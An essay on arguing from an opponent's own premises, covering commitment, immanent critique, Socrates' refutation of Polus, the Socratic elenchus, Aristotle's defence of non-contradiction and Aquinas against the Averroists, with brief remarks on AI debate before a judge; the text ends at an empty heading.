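# Arguing from an opponent's own premises: immanent critique, its limits, and its use in debates between AI systems

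## What it means to argue from an opponent's own premises

Arguing from an opponent's own premises means criticising an opinion using statements its holder already accepts. A premise is a statement offered as a reason for a conclusion. The critic does not have to believe the premises. He uses them unchanged to draw out a consequence that the holder does not want, which the holder must then address. Socrates, Aquinas and Marx argued this way, and people do it daily in parliaments and at home. The method has recently become important to researchers who have AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

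Suppose a town councillor has said for years that the council should give no public money to private clubs, but then votes for a grant to the local golf club. A resident who thinks the grant is a mistake can argue against it in several ways.

She can say that public money should go first to the people who have least, and that few of them play golf. The councillor has never accepted this principle and may think it wrong. Her objection is then external criticism, which means criticism by standards that the holder of the view does not accept. It may still be sound, because if the principle is true and the golfers are well off, the grant is a mistake whatever the councillor thinks. But he can dismiss the objection unless she first persuades him of the principle, and that could take longer than the dispute about the grant.

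She can also look for common ground, meaning premises that both sides accept. Perhaps both think the council should not borrow to pay for leisure, and both know that this year's leisure budget is gone. If so, each has a reason to oppose the grant, and she has relied only on premises she would defend herself.

Or she can argue from his premises and leave her own opinions out of it. The councillor said that private clubs should get no public money, and the golf club is private, so by his own account the council should not pay. She may think his rule is silly, perhaps because she is the secretary of the bowls club, which is also private and would welcome a grant. That doesn't affect the argument, because its premises are his commitments and she need not share them. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher Hitchcock says this is what "ad hominem" originally meant: an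 argument addressed to the man, without attacking him. He writes that anyone who faces such an argument must accept the conclusion, retract something he conceded, or challenge the inference. So the councillor can change his vote, give up his rule, or deny that the rule covers this case, on the ground that anyone who pays the fee may play the course.

### What a person believes and what he is committed to

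The councillor may have adopted his rule because it is popular with local taxpayers, not because he believes it. The resident cannot tell, and for her purpose she does not need to. A commitment is a statement that a person has made or conceded and that others can hold him to, whether or not he believes it.

The argumentation theorist Walton (1993) argues in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that a commitment is something others infer from a person's words and conduct, not a state of mind. His first example is the old trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is unfair to someone who has never admitted to cheating, but it can be reasonable if she admitted it under cross-examination a minute ago. Its fairness depends on what she has conceded so far, not on what she or the questioner privately believes.

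Commitments also differ in how much they oblige the speaker to do. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, separates assertions from mere concessions. Someone who asserts a statement has to defend it if asked, but someone who merely concedes it only has to let the other side use it. If the resident asks the councillor whether the golf club is private and he answers "I suppose so", she may use the answer in her argument but may not demand that he prove it. Krabbe counts that demand as a subtle form of the straw man, the fallacy of attacking a view that the opponent does not hold.

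The resident doesn't have to defend the premises of her argument, since they are his and she may not believe them, and he doesn't have to defend whatever he merely conceded. An argument from commitments can therefore be flawless in its reasoning and still rest on a statement that nobody has given a reason for.

The councillor's vote raises a further difficulty because it is an action rather than a statement. Walton allows conduct as evidence of commitment, and he calls commitments that a person has never put into words "dark-side" commitments, as opposed to the "light-side" ones on the record. In his example, a man named Smith has often lectured his wife on putting family before work. When the day-care centre calls to say that Smith's daughter is sick, he wants to stay in his business meeting, and his wife tells him that he does not practise what he preaches. She reasonably infers from his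 conduct that he is more committed to his job than to his family, but the inference holds only until Smith gives an explanation that defeats it.

An inferred commitment is easier to deny when the inference relies less on what someone said. Walton's example is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that proposed a vastly expanded national health-care system. Critics objected that real conservatives should oppose government bureaucracy wherever the private sector can provide the service. Defenders answered that conservatism had room for compassion. Walton thinks the critics had enough to make the Foundation explain itself, but not enough to refute it, even though they inferred its commitment from what conservatives generally hold rather than from a statement by the Foundation. According to Walton, the simplest test for a suspected commitment is to ask the other side directly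 whether they hold it.

Commitments would be of little use to a critic if people could drop them at will. Yet, as Krabbe points out, a person who never takes anything back, however good the arguments against him, is hardly a reasonable partner in discussion. Krabbe therefore allows retractions but attaches consequences to them. A speaker who withdraws one of his reasons also loses any reasons that worked only together with it and any he had given in its support. Krabbe tentatively suggests a stricter rule for hidden commitments that come to light during a discussion, under which the speaker could not withdraw them until the discussion ended. Either rule would strengthen the resident's position without making the councillor's commitments any more likely to be true.

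### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The resident's case comes down to three statements:

- The council should never give public money to a private club.
- The golf club is a private club.
- The council should give the golf club this grant.

The three claims are inconsistent, meaning that any two can be true together but all three cannot. If the resident has read his speeches and vote correctly, the councillor is committed to the rule and to the grant, and he can hardly deny that the club is private. People who get this far in an argument often conclude that the holder is inconsistent, that his position is false, or that the rival position is true. These are separate conclusions, and the resident needs more support for each than for the one before.

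She has shown, or as good as shown, that the councillor is inconsistent, so he now has to give something up. Krabbe illustrates this with a short exchange in which a man, asked whether he ever answers a question, says that he never does. The questioner asks whether that was his answer, and when the man says yes, points out that he has just answered a question. The man retreats to "Well, sometimes." In a dialogue system that Krabbe takes from the logician Charles Hamblin, one party can call on the other to resolve a contradiction. A speaker committed to both a statement and its negation must then drop one of them, but can choose which.

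Krabbe's example makes the step from inconsistent to false look shorter than it usually is. The man who never answers questions has answered one in front of a witness, so everybody can see which of his statements has to go. Nothing that happened in the council chamber settles the matter for the councillor. Call his rule A, the description of the club B and the grant C. What the resident has shown is

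not (A and B and C),

or in words, that at least one of the three is false. To get from there to "A is false" she would need B and C to be true, and to get to "C is false" she would need A and B. B is easy to establish, since the club will have a membership list. But she wants to show that the grant is wrong, and for that she needs the rule to be true, which she may not believe for a moment. A councillor across the chamber who likes the grant could take the same three statements and conclude that the rule was too strict all along. The clash is equally good evidence for both of them.

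The philosopher Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, finds the same gap in the criticism of whole societies. His example is a nation whose foreign-policy makers see themselves as deeply concerned with human rights everywhere, while the nation's actions show no regard for them. Pointing out the mismatch does not settle whether they should change their actions or their beliefs about what they ought to do. Stahl adds that some practices are better than their participants' ideas about them, and that people can behave unjustly without being inconsistent. In the town council example, the golf grant may be sensible and the rule foolish. And if a councillor had voted for every private club that applied and never spoken against such grants, the resident would have had no inconsistency to point out, however badly the councillor spent the money.

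Whether the resident has shown that the councillor's "position" is false depends on what the word means. If it means everything he has committed himself to (the rule, the grant and the description of the club), then she has, because a set of statements that cannot all be true contains at least one falsehood. But she has not shown that the rule alone, or the grant alone, is false. A critic who proves that the whole set contains a falsehood and then claims that a particular part is false has moved to a different conclusion, and the change is not always easy to notice.

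In Aristotle's account, a refutation holds only relative to the person who granted its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes how the questioner collects the answerer's replies and deduces from them the contradictory of the answerer's thesis. Someone who would have replied differently can watch the exchange and keep the thesis. Hitchcock concludes that arguing from an opponent's commitments is legitimate but has limited probative value. He thinks the mistake is to claim to have proved the conclusion to someone other than the opponent, and he calls this "illicit metabasis", a term he takes from the logicians Parry and Hacker.

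Even showing that an opponent's view is false may not show that the rival position is true. The falsehood of one view guarantees the truth of another only when the two are contradictories, so that one of them has to be true. Suppose the resident finds independent grounds for thinking the councillor's rule, "no private club should ever get public money", is false. If the rule is false, it follows only that some private club, at some time, may properly get some. If she wants to establish that every club in town deserves a grant, she has made almost no progress, since his rule and her claim can both be false.

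John Locke, who defined this way of arguing in 1690, seems too severe in thinking that it brings nobody nearer to the truth. People learn something when they find that one of three statements must be false, even if nobody can yet say which. Walton adds that people who have to defend their commitments against an opponent often find out what those commitments are, and so understand their own position better even when the dispute stays open. The councillor may discover that he objects to public money for private clubs and never objected to the clubs themselves, even though nobody has shown whether the grant was right or wrong.

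Socrates, Aquinas, the Buddhist philosophers Bhāviveka and Candrakīrti, Marx and the builders of AI debates all had to ask what an opponent's own premises can prove. Their cases test how far an argument from commitments supports each of the three conclusions.

### Immanent critique, personal attack and steelmanning

Immanent critique is criticism of a view or a social practice by standards it contains itself. The resident engages in it if she criticises the council's grant scheme instead of the councillor, pointing out that the scheme's stated purpose is to open sport to everybody but most of its money goes to clubs with waiting lists. Stahl reserves the term for a more ambitious critique that finds norms in a practice which go beyond both what its members do and what they think they are doing. He calls simply comparing conduct with self-image "internal critique".

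A personal attack is a reply aimed at the opponent's character, motives or circumstances, and it is what most people now mean by "ad hominem". An example is "He only voted for it because his brother is the club treasurer". This may be true, and voters may want to know it, but it doesn't affect whether the councillor's three statements can all be true at once.

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing view that the critic can build, even if the opponent never stated it. The resident might decide that the strongest form of the councillor's rule is that public money should not pay for places the public cannot enter. A golf course open to everyone passes that test, so her charge of inconsistency fails against the improved rule, and she needs a different objection.

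### When a third party decides

The resident is probably also speaking to the people in the public seats, some of whom vote. Walton observes that in a debate, unlike a discussion between two people who want to settle something, each side's real aim is to win over a third party, often an audience or a referee. The audience may not share the councillor's commitments. A listener who never cared about the rule on private clubs gets no reason from this argument to oppose the grant, although he may well trust the councillor less.

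In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, picks the winner. A judge that can't check the facts may still notice when one debater contradicts itself, so the value of the verdict depends partly on what a contradiction proves.

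## What Socrates' refutation of Polus proves

One of the most famous arguments from an opponent's commitments takes up about two pages of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation). Socrates is talking to Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric who envies men who can kill or banish anyone they like. Polus's example of a happy man is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, cousin and seven-year-old brother. Socrates replies that an unjust king is wretched, because doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus laughs and invites him to ask anyone present whether they agree.

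Socrates refuses to settle the dispute by a vote. He says that a man in court can lose to a crowd of respectable false witnesses, so he will call only Polus as a witness. He predicts that Polus will agree that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, because Polus, like everybody else, already believes this. Socrates has therefore promised to show both that the claim is true and that Polus believes it.

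### The argument step by step

Polus starts by saying that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but that doing it is more shameful (Lamb's word is "fouler"). He sees no conflict between these views because he does not think that the shameful and the bad are the same thing. Plenty of people would agree with him. They think it is shabby to cheat a customer, but they would still rather cheat than be cheated.

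Socrates then asks what makes things fine, which is the opposite of shameful. A body is fine, he suggests, either because it is useful for something or because it pleases the people who look at it. Polus can think of no other reason. He agrees to the same account of colours, sounds, laws and studies, and even compliments Socrates on the definition. It follows that things are shameful because they are painful or bad, and that the more shameful of two things must exceed the other in pain, in badness or in both. Roberts, in *Callicles' Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato's Gorgias*, finds three premises that do the work:

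1. One thing is more shameful than another if and only if it is more painful or worse.
2. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.

The first two premises imply that doing wrong is either more painful than suffering it or worse. The third rules out its being more painful, so doing wrong is worse. Polus grants the third without hesitation, since hardly anyone thinks a robbery hurts the robber more than his victim.

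Socrates asks whether anybody would choose what is both worse and more shameful. Plato has Polus reply guardedly, "I think not, by this argument at least." Socrates, less guarded, answers that he spoke the truth, and then builds on the same admission. Just punishment is fine, so it must be pleasant or beneficial, and since it is not pleasant, it must do the wrongdoer good. By the end of the conversation, Socrates says he has proved that Archelaus is the most wretched of men because he escaped punishment.

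### Painful to whom?

Critics most dispute the step from premise 1 to premise 3. Gregory Vlastos, an American scholar of ancient philosophy, attacked it in a 1967 article, and Pakaluk (2005), in *Was Polus Refuted?*, restates his objection that the two premises concern different people's pain. When Socrates explains what makes a body fine, the pleasure belongs to the person looking at it, so the matching pain in premise 1 should also belong to an onlooker. In premise 3 the pain belongs to the wrongdoer and his victim. If "painful" means "painful to an onlooker" in both premises, Polus has no reason to grant premise 3, because people who watch a crime may well find the criminal's part more painful to contemplate than the victim's. If it means "painful to the people involved", premise 1 is false, because acts can be shameful without hurting anyone who takes part in them. Socrates mentions onlookers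 only when he is discussing bodies, and stops when he moves on to laws.

It is similarly unclear from premise 1 whose harm makes an act "worse". If theft is shameful because it harms the victim or the city, Polus could agree that it is a worse thing to do and still prefer to be the thief. Socrates concludes that nobody would choose theft, so he needs it to be worse for the thief.

Pakaluk defends the argument against the charge that it relies on two senses of a word. In the blog post *challenge reiterated* (2005), he argues that Socrates could fairly assume that people are drawn to things only as pleasant or good, and repelled by them only as painful or bad. On that assumption, anyone who calls an act shameful must do so because it is painful or bad. This makes premise 1 more plausible, though it does not settle whose harm is in question. Pakaluk also raises a second objection, about the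 scope of the conclusion. Socrates compares doing a wrong, such as murder or theft, with suffering that same wrong. Even if it is worse to murder than to be murdered, it does not follow that it is worse to tell a small lie than to be murdered, and Socrates needs a claim that strong.

According to *The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016), Socrates' argument against Polus is incomplete but not fallacious, because one of its main premises needs support that Plato supplies only later, in the conversation with Callicles and the closing myth. That may well be right about the dialogue as a whole, but it does little to help the argument with Polus, who granted the premise before anyone had offered him that support.

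### Callicles' diagnosis

In Plato's telling, Callicles, who speaks next, thinks that Polus lost because he was ashamed. He says Polus should never have conceded that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and did so only because he did not dare to say what he thought. Polus had earlier made the same charge against his own teacher, Gorgias, who was embarrassed to deny that he would teach his pupils justice and then contradicted himself.

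Callicles also objects to how Socrates uses the word "shameful". He says that by nature whatever is worse is more shameful, so suffering wrong is more shameful than doing it, and that doing wrong is more shameful only by convention, under rules that the weak majority invented to hold back the strong. In his view, Polus meant shameful by convention, but Socrates drew conclusions as if Polus had meant shameful by nature. Roberts shows that if premise 1 is about what is shameful by nature and premise 2 is about what is shameful by convention, the conclusion no longer follows, and Polus can consistently hold all his original opinions.

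The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because someone who concedes a point out of shame says what he thinks is false, while someone caught by an ambiguity says what he thinks is true and is misunderstood. Roberts agrees with another scholar, James Doyle, that Callicles reads too much into Polus, who never shows any sign of opposing nature to convention. Polus also doesn't seem embarrassed when Socrates asks which is more shameful, since he answers at once.

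Still, the charge of shame would matter if it were true. Polus's reason for conceding the point would make no difference in an ordinary argument from commitments, but Socrates promised to produce Polus as a witness to what he believes. He insists on sincere answers elsewhere too. The philosopher Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, recalls that when the sophist Protagoras offers to let a premise stand "if you wish", Socrates angrily refuses. If Callicles is right, Socrates has shown that Polus's commitments are inconsistent, but he can't claim Polus as a witness.

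### The problem of the elenchus

Scholars use "elenchus", the Latin form of a Greek word for refutation, for the way Socrates questions people in Plato's early dialogues. A 1983 article by Vlastos has shaped the debate about it ever since. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of that debate, sets out the pattern he found. Somebody asserts a moral thesis as his own belief. Socrates gets him to agree to further premises, without arguing for them, and the two then agree that these premises entail the opposite of the thesis. Socrates then declares the thesis false.

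The survey's example comes from the *Charmides*, in which the young Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint. He agrees that sound-mindedness is always fine and that restraint sometimes isn't, so he concludes that sound-mindedness is not restraint. He could just as well have decided that restraint is always fine, or that sound-mindedness sometimes isn't. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has only shown that it conflicts with premises that nobody in the conversation has argued for.

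Polus is in the same position as the councillor with his rule and his grant, except that he has four statements to reconcile, the three premises and his thesis, T, that doing wrong is not worse than suffering it. A mathematician who derives a contradiction from an assumption may reject the assumption, because he has already proved everything else he used. Socrates has not proved the three premises, but has only got Polus to agree to them.

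Vlastos thought that Socrates had a way to close the gap. On his reading, Socrates assumes that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. He also assumes that his own moral beliefs are consistent. If one of them were false, he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, which the second assumption rules out. So all his moral beliefs are true. Since he believes the premises he gets people to accept, those are true as well, and what he deduces from them is proved. His evidence for both assumptions is experience. Everyone he has refuted turned out to hold beliefs that contradicted the thesis they defended, and nobody has yet caught him in a contradiction.

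Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith found that the deduction has a gap, because Vlastos's second assumption covers only moral beliefs, and the true beliefs that contradict a false moral belief need not be moral. They also pointed out that no number of refutations could support the first assumption, since a refutation shows that a person's beliefs are inconsistent but not which of them are true. Beliefs can also be consistent without all being true, as when a man believes both that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly.

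Richard Kraut, who replied to Vlastos in the same journal volume, denied that there was a problem to solve. He argued that every argument has to start from premises it does not argue for, and that Socrates starts from ones that seem to him plainly true. Kraut added that Socrates has only so many arguments, so it would be arrogant of him to suppose that he could find a new one every time an opponent took back a premise. Vlastos then conceded that there was no evidence for his first assumption outside the *Gorgias*. He now said that in the dialogues he took to be earlier, Socrates simply chooses premises so reasonable and so deeply rooted in the other man's thinking that he does not expect anyone to give them up to save a thesis. Nobody in those dialogues does, but in the *Gorgias* Callicles recommends it.

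Later commentators mostly look for a reason to trust the premises more than the thesis. Ronald Polansky suggested that Socrates relies on opinions that most people, or the wise, already accept, and that startling conclusions can follow from very ordinary premises. Santana, also discussed in the survey, proposed that the premises weigh more because both speakers accept them, while only one accepts the thesis. *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), a dissertation, likewise centers on whether the two speakers are justified in believing the premises. That is surely the right question, but it moves the argument onto common ground. If premise 1 deserves belief because thoughtful people generally hold it, Polus's agreement adds very little, and Socrates would have had the same proof if Polus had refused to answer.

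Hugh Benson argued instead that Socrates can show only inconsistency, and that his immediate purpose requires no more. A person who knows what courage is must at least have consistent beliefs about it, so someone whose beliefs about courage are inconsistent does not have the knowledge he claims, whichever of the beliefs is false. Benson's account fits many of the early dialogues better than it fits the *Gorgias*, where Socrates plainly claims more. Later in the dialogue he says that "reasons of steel and adamant" hold his conclusions in place. In the same speech he adds that he does not know how the matter stands, only that nobody he has met has been able to deny it without looking ridiculous. That record is some evidence for his conclusions, but it covers only the people he happened to question, most of whom had learned the conventions that Callicles wants to throw out.

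### Four exits

According to Hitchcock, an opponent can accept the conclusion, retract a concession, or challenge the inference. One way to challenge the inference is to claim that a word changed its meaning during the argument. This is worth treating as a fourth reply because it lets the opponent keep everything he has said.

Polus accepts the conclusion, with a small reservation about "this argument", but he might have done better to reject a premise. He could hardly reject the third, because he admires Archelaus and would not say that murderers suffer more than their victims. Callicles rejects the second. The first is probably the weakest, since Polus could say that some acts are shameful because they are unfair or break a promise, however little pain or harm they cause. If he had said this when Socrates asked for another reason, the refutation would have stopped there.

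Polus can't reject the inference from the three premises as Roberts writes them, because it is valid. He could still resist what comes after by asking why nobody would choose an act that is worse for other people, or why a conclusion about theft should hold when one man's wrong is trivial and another's is monstrous.

Callicles, in the dialogue, and Vlastos, in 1967, both argued that the refutation depends on an ambiguity. This reply is the easiest to abuse, because a speaker who makes it retracts nothing. He should at least state the two meanings and show which premise needs which, as Vlastos did with "painful". Socrates accepts that Polus can still avoid a conclusion by rejecting what he agreed to earlier. When Polus calls a later conclusion extraordinary but admits that it agrees with what went before, Socrates replies, "either that must be upset, or this necessarily follows."

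### How much doubt an inconsistency requires

So far we have assumed that Polus either believes a statement or doesn't. Most people are surer of some things than of others, and with probability theory we can say more exactly what a refutation requires of them.

Let a person's doubt about a statement be 1 minus his confidence in it, so that someone who is 0.9 confident has a doubt of 0.1. If several statements cannot all be true, it is certain that at least one is false. The probability that at least one is false can never be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. The doubts must therefore add up to at least 1:

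doubt(A₁) + doubt(A₂) + … + doubt(Aₙ) ≥ 1.

If a man is 0.9 confident in each of three statements that cannot all be true, his confidence levels are incoherent, meaning that no assignment of probabilities allows them. His doubts add up to 0.3, but they must add up to at least 1 because at least one of the statements is false. He therefore has to add at least 0.7 more doubt across the three. If he wants to trust them equally, he can be at most two-thirds confident in each.

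If Polus is 0.9 confident of each of the three premises, his doubts about them total 0.3, so his doubt about T must be at least 0.7. He should then think it more likely than not that doing wrong is worse. But it would be just as coherent for him to be 0.95 confident of T and 0.9 confident of each of premises 2 and 3. Those doubts total 0.25, so he would have to doubt premise 1 by at least 0.75. The rule sets a minimum for his total doubt but doesn't determine how he distributes it. It would be reasonable for him to put much of it on premise 1, since he had first met that premise only a minute earlier, when he couldn't think of an objection to it, and he had been so sure of T that he said nobody in the world believed otherwise.

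Long arguments do worse on this measure. If a critic needs ten premises and his opponent holds each at 0.9, the opponent's doubts add up to 1.0, and he can be as confident of his thesis as he likes. Three such premises may be enough to force him to change his mind.

An author is in a similar position when he writes a preface. The philosopher David Makinson described the case in 1965. Someone has written a careful book and believes everything in it, but writes in the preface that it is bound to contain mistakes. The claims in the book and the sentence in the preface cannot all be true, yet he seems perfectly reasonable. Say that the book makes 100 claims and that he is 0.99 confident of each. If the claims are independent of one another, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one mistake is then about 0.63.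 (If the claims stand or fall together, a flawless book can be as likely as 0.99, but the expected number of mistakes is still one.)

The sum of his doubts explains why he is coherent. His doubts about the claims add up to 1.0, which is already enough, and his doubt of 0.37 about the preface brings the total to 1.37. A critic who points out that his 101 statements are inconsistent is repeating what he has just said himself. A man who is 0.9 sure of each of three incompatible statements has no such defence, because his doubts add up to only 0.3 and coherence requires at least 1.0.

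The author would also gain little by making himself consistent. If he deleted the sentence in the preface, he would lose a claim that is probably true, and if he deleted other claims at random, he would mostly lose true ones. Davidson makes the general point that some of anyone's beliefs are almost certainly false and nobody knows which, so making them consistent may reduce a person's knowledge as easily as increase it. Polus's four statements need attention because there are so few of them, but he still needs to know something about shame and harm before he can tell which to give up.

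### A premise that nobody can take back

In *Metaphysics* IV.4, Aristotle looks for a refutation that his opponent cannot escape. He is defending the principle of non-contradiction, according to which the same thing cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. He thinks nobody can prove it in the ordinary way, because any proof would have to rely on it. He instead offers a proof by refutation, directed at someone who denies the principle, in which the opponent has to supply the premise.

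Aristotle asks only that his opponent say something that means something, both to himself and to his listener. He does not ask him to assert that something is so and not otherwise, since the opponent could object that this assumes the point in dispute. If the opponent won't say anything meaningful, there is no argument to have with him, and Aristotle compares him to a plant. If he says "man" and the word means "two-footed animal", then anything that is a man must be a two-footed animal and, Aristotle argues, cannot also fail to be one. So the same thing cannot be a man and not a man, at least in the sense the opponent has just given the word.

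Two of the replies open to Polus are much harder to use here. The premise is only that the opponent's words mean something, and he cannot comfortably withdraw it, because his denial of the principle would then mean nothing. (The ancient sceptics, who tried to argue without asserting a thesis of their own, pose a harder problem.) Saying that "man" is ambiguous does not help him either, because Aristotle allows the word as many meanings as the opponent wants, provided that their number is limited, and gives each a separate name.

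The inference is more open to attack. Aristotle moves from "it must be a two-footed animal" to "it cannot also fail to be one", and someone who denies the principle of non-contradiction will not allow that step without an argument. He can even accept the conclusion that the same thing cannot be a man and not a man, and add that it can. Polus had to give up T when he accepted Socrates' conclusion, because he assumed that he could not keep both. Aristotle's opponent has never granted that, and pointing out contradictions in his position will not make him grant it.

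How far Aristotle succeeds depends on how much his opponent denies. Aristotle's case is very strong against someone who thinks that every contradiction is true. Such a person cannot tell anybody anything definite, because if he says that a thing is a man, he must also say that it is not a man and, as Aristotle remarks, that it is a wall and a warship too. His behaviour also conflicts with his claim. He walks to Megara when he thinks he should, and he walks round a well instead of into it, so he evidently does not think that falling in and not falling in are the same.

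Few people hold that view. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz objected in 1910 that much of Aristotle's reasoning works only against an opponent who rejects the principle in every case. The philosopher Graham Priest, who thinks that some contradictions are true, has since made the same objection. His usual example is the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Someone who accepts that contradiction and very few others can still use the word "man" with the definite meaning Aristotle requires, and will still avoid walking into wells.

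Aristotle shows, even against an opponent who rejects the principle of non-contradiction entirely, that anyone who wants to say something definite must treat some contradictions as ruled out. This result is stronger than the one Socrates got from Polus, because it applies to everyone who takes part in a discussion, while Polus's concessions bound only Polus. But even if speakers cannot do without a principle, it could still be false of something they talk about, and Aristotle's argument does not rule this out.

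## How Aquinas chose his premises against the Averroists

In *St. Thomas Aquinas* (1933), a short popular biography of the thirteenth-century theologian, G. K. Chesterton says that it is no good telling an atheist that he is an atheist, or proving a man wrong on principles that only somebody else holds. He concludes that we should either argue with a man "on his grounds and not ours" or not argue with him at all. Hegel had set much the same requirement for a refutation more than a century earlier.

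Chesterton took the maxim from the end of Aquinas's 1270 treatise *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* ("On the unity of the intellect, against the Averroists"), where Aquinas says that he has used the arguments and teachings of "the philosophers themselves, not the documents of faith". Chesterton takes this to mean that Aquinas argued on his opponents' grounds. That is only partly right, because the philosophers were chiefly Aristotle and his Greek and Arabic followers, and Aquinas relied on Aristotle almost as heavily as his opponents did.

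### One intellect for everybody

Averroes, or Ibn Rushd, was a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba whose commentaries on Aristotle were so influential that Latin readers called him the Commentator. Aristotle had written about the part of the mind that takes in ideas, which medieval writers called the possible intellect. Averroes held that it is a single substance, separate from the body, and that all humans share it. If two students grasp the same theorem, this one intellect grasps it, using images in each student's imagination.

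The view draws on Aristotle, who says that the intellect has no bodily organ and is "separate". His followers also thought that two things of the same kind are two because they are made of different matter, so it was hard to see how something without matter could exist in many copies. Several masters at the University of Paris found this convincing, most famously Siger of Brabant.

The obvious Christian objection to the Averroists was that if only one intellect, common to everybody, survives death, no individual is left to reward or punish. Aquinas mentions this in his second paragraph but sets it aside, because he wants to show that the Averroists' view conflicts with philosophy as much as with faith. He complains that some people don't care for Latin writers and say they prefer the Peripatetics, the school of Aristotle, though they have read only Aristotle himself. He therefore begins with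 Aristotle.

The first two chapters go through Aristotle's *On the Soul* and the opinions of later Greek and Arab philosophers. At the end of them, Aquinas says he only wanted to show that writers outside the Latin world had also rejected the error, not to refute it by the authority of philosophers. If the chapters succeed, an Averroist cannot both follow Aristotle and believe in a single intellect. But he could still decide that Aristotle was wrong, just as the councillor could give up his rule and keep his grant. Aquinas needs the other three chapters to show that the Averroist thesis is false.

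Anyone who argues from an opponent's favourite book also runs the risk that the opponent knows it better. Aquinas had already used a passage of *On the Soul* against Averroes in the earlier *Summa contra Gentiles*. Joseph Rickaby remarks in a note to his translation, *Of God and His Creatures*, that Averroes would have had a reply. After saying that some parts of the soul cannot exist apart from the body, Aristotle adds that others perhaps can, because they are not the actuality of anything bodily. Rickaby thinks Aquinas recognised the strength of this reply and adjusted his position in 1270. In the treatise, Aquinas says that the soul is the form of the body, but that one of its powers, the intellect, does not work through any organ.

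### "This man understands"

His main argument starts from something he expects nobody to deny:

1. This particular man, say Socrates, understands things.
2. Whatever a thing first acts by is its form.
3. What Socrates first understands by is his intellect.

He concludes from these premises that the intellect belongs to the form of Socrates' body. For an Aristotelian, a thing's form is what makes it the kind of thing it is, and the form of a living body is its soul. Since there are many human bodies, there are many souls and therefore many intellects.

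Aquinas defends the first premise by saying that we would never ask about the intellect unless we understood something, so an Averroist who asks about it is already an example of someone who understands. The second premise comes from Aristotle, and Aquinas adds his own argument that a thing acts only insofar as it is actually something, and its form makes it so. He therefore believes both premises and has reason to think his opponents do too.

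Averroes accepted the first premise but explained it differently. On his account, the shared intellect thinks by using images in Socrates' imagination, and this connection is enough for us to say that Socrates understands. Aquinas replies that when somebody looks at a coloured wall, the wall's colour is present in his sight, but nobody concludes that the wall can see. In the same way, if the shared intellect uses the images in Socrates, it understands those images, but Socrates himself does not understand anything.

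Other Averroists said that the intellect moves the body, roughly as a sailor moves a boat, and that the two together make up the man. Aquinas objects that we attribute understanding to the sailor and not to the boat. Nor does it help the Averroist that one thing can act through another, because we attribute a tool's action to its user but not the user's action to the tool. A carpenter saws with his saw, but the saw does not make the table. If the intellect uses Socrates as a tool, we may attribute what Socrates does to the intellect, but it does not follow that Socrates understands when the intellect does.

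Aquinas concludes that his opponents must either admit that they understand nothing, and so have no place in the debate, or accept what Aristotle says. This resembles Aristotle's argument against people who deny the principle of non-contradiction, where the opponent supplies the premise by saying anything meaningful. Aquinas's version is easier to escape. Someone who takes part in a debate can hardly deny that understanding is going on and that he is involved in it, but he can still deny that the understanding is his own act, which the argument requires.

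At least one master seems to have refused to grant this. *Disputation on the Unity of the Intellect* (2019) quotes a recollection of a "great master" in Paris who took the Commentator's side. He held that a man understands only in the sense that the heavens do, because a separate intellect moves them, as medieval astronomers commonly supposed. Aquinas had considered this reply and thought it explained a difficult case by a harder one, since we know about higher intellects only by starting from our own. That seems a good answer, but the master had still found a way to withdraw the premise and keep arguing.

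Aquinas does better with a second argument, about responsibility. He says the will belongs to the intellect, so if Socrates has no intellect of his own, he has no will either. Nobody could then praise or blame him for what he does, and it would be pointless to take advice or pass laws. An Averroist can redefine "understands" much more easily than he can stop blaming people.

### Premises that Aquinas did not share

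In a few places Aquinas does argue from premises he rejects. The Averroists claimed that when you and I both understand what a stone is, we must understand one and the same thing. If we understood two things, they would have something in common, which would be the real object of understanding, and the same argument would then apply to that object, without end. They inferred that there is only one intellect.

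Aquinas points out that this reasoning, if sound, applies to every intellect and not only to human ones, so there can be only one intellect in the whole universe. The separate intellects in which Aristotelians believed would disappear, and ours would be God himself. The Averroists wanted neither result. Aquinas uses their argument here to show that it proves too much, and he says that he is drawing the conclusion on their reasoning. He then gives his own view, that you and I understand one nature, that of the stone, each through a likeness of it in our own mind. Readers who never accepted the Averroist argument need that second part, because the first gives them no reason to believe anything about intellects.

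Aquinas also attacks an opponent who professed to be a Christian and said that by reason he necessarily concluded there is one intellect, while firmly holding the opposite by faith. Aquinas answers that a necessary proof can only have a necessary truth as its conclusion, and the opposite of a necessary truth is impossible, so the man would have faith in something impossible. Chesterton has Siger teach outright that there are two contradictory truths, one for nature and one for religion. But the sentence Aquinas quotes does not say this. Aquinas draws that consequence himself, and his opponent could have avoided it by saying that by "reason" he meant Aristotle's principles, that the single intellect follows from them, and that one of them must be false.

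In one passage, Aquinas has to answer an argument from the Averroists. Aristotle thought that the world and the people in it had always existed. The Averroists argued that if each of these people had an immortal intellect, there would by now be infinitely many intellects, which they considered absurd. Aquinas quotes Algazel, the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, who saw nothing wrong with infinitely many souls. He adds that the problem need not trouble Catholics in any case, since they hold that the world had a beginning. This reply is fair, because nobody has to defend a premise he never granted. It does appeal to faith, which Aquinas had meant to avoid in this book, but he uses it only to answer an objection.

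### What the condemnations show

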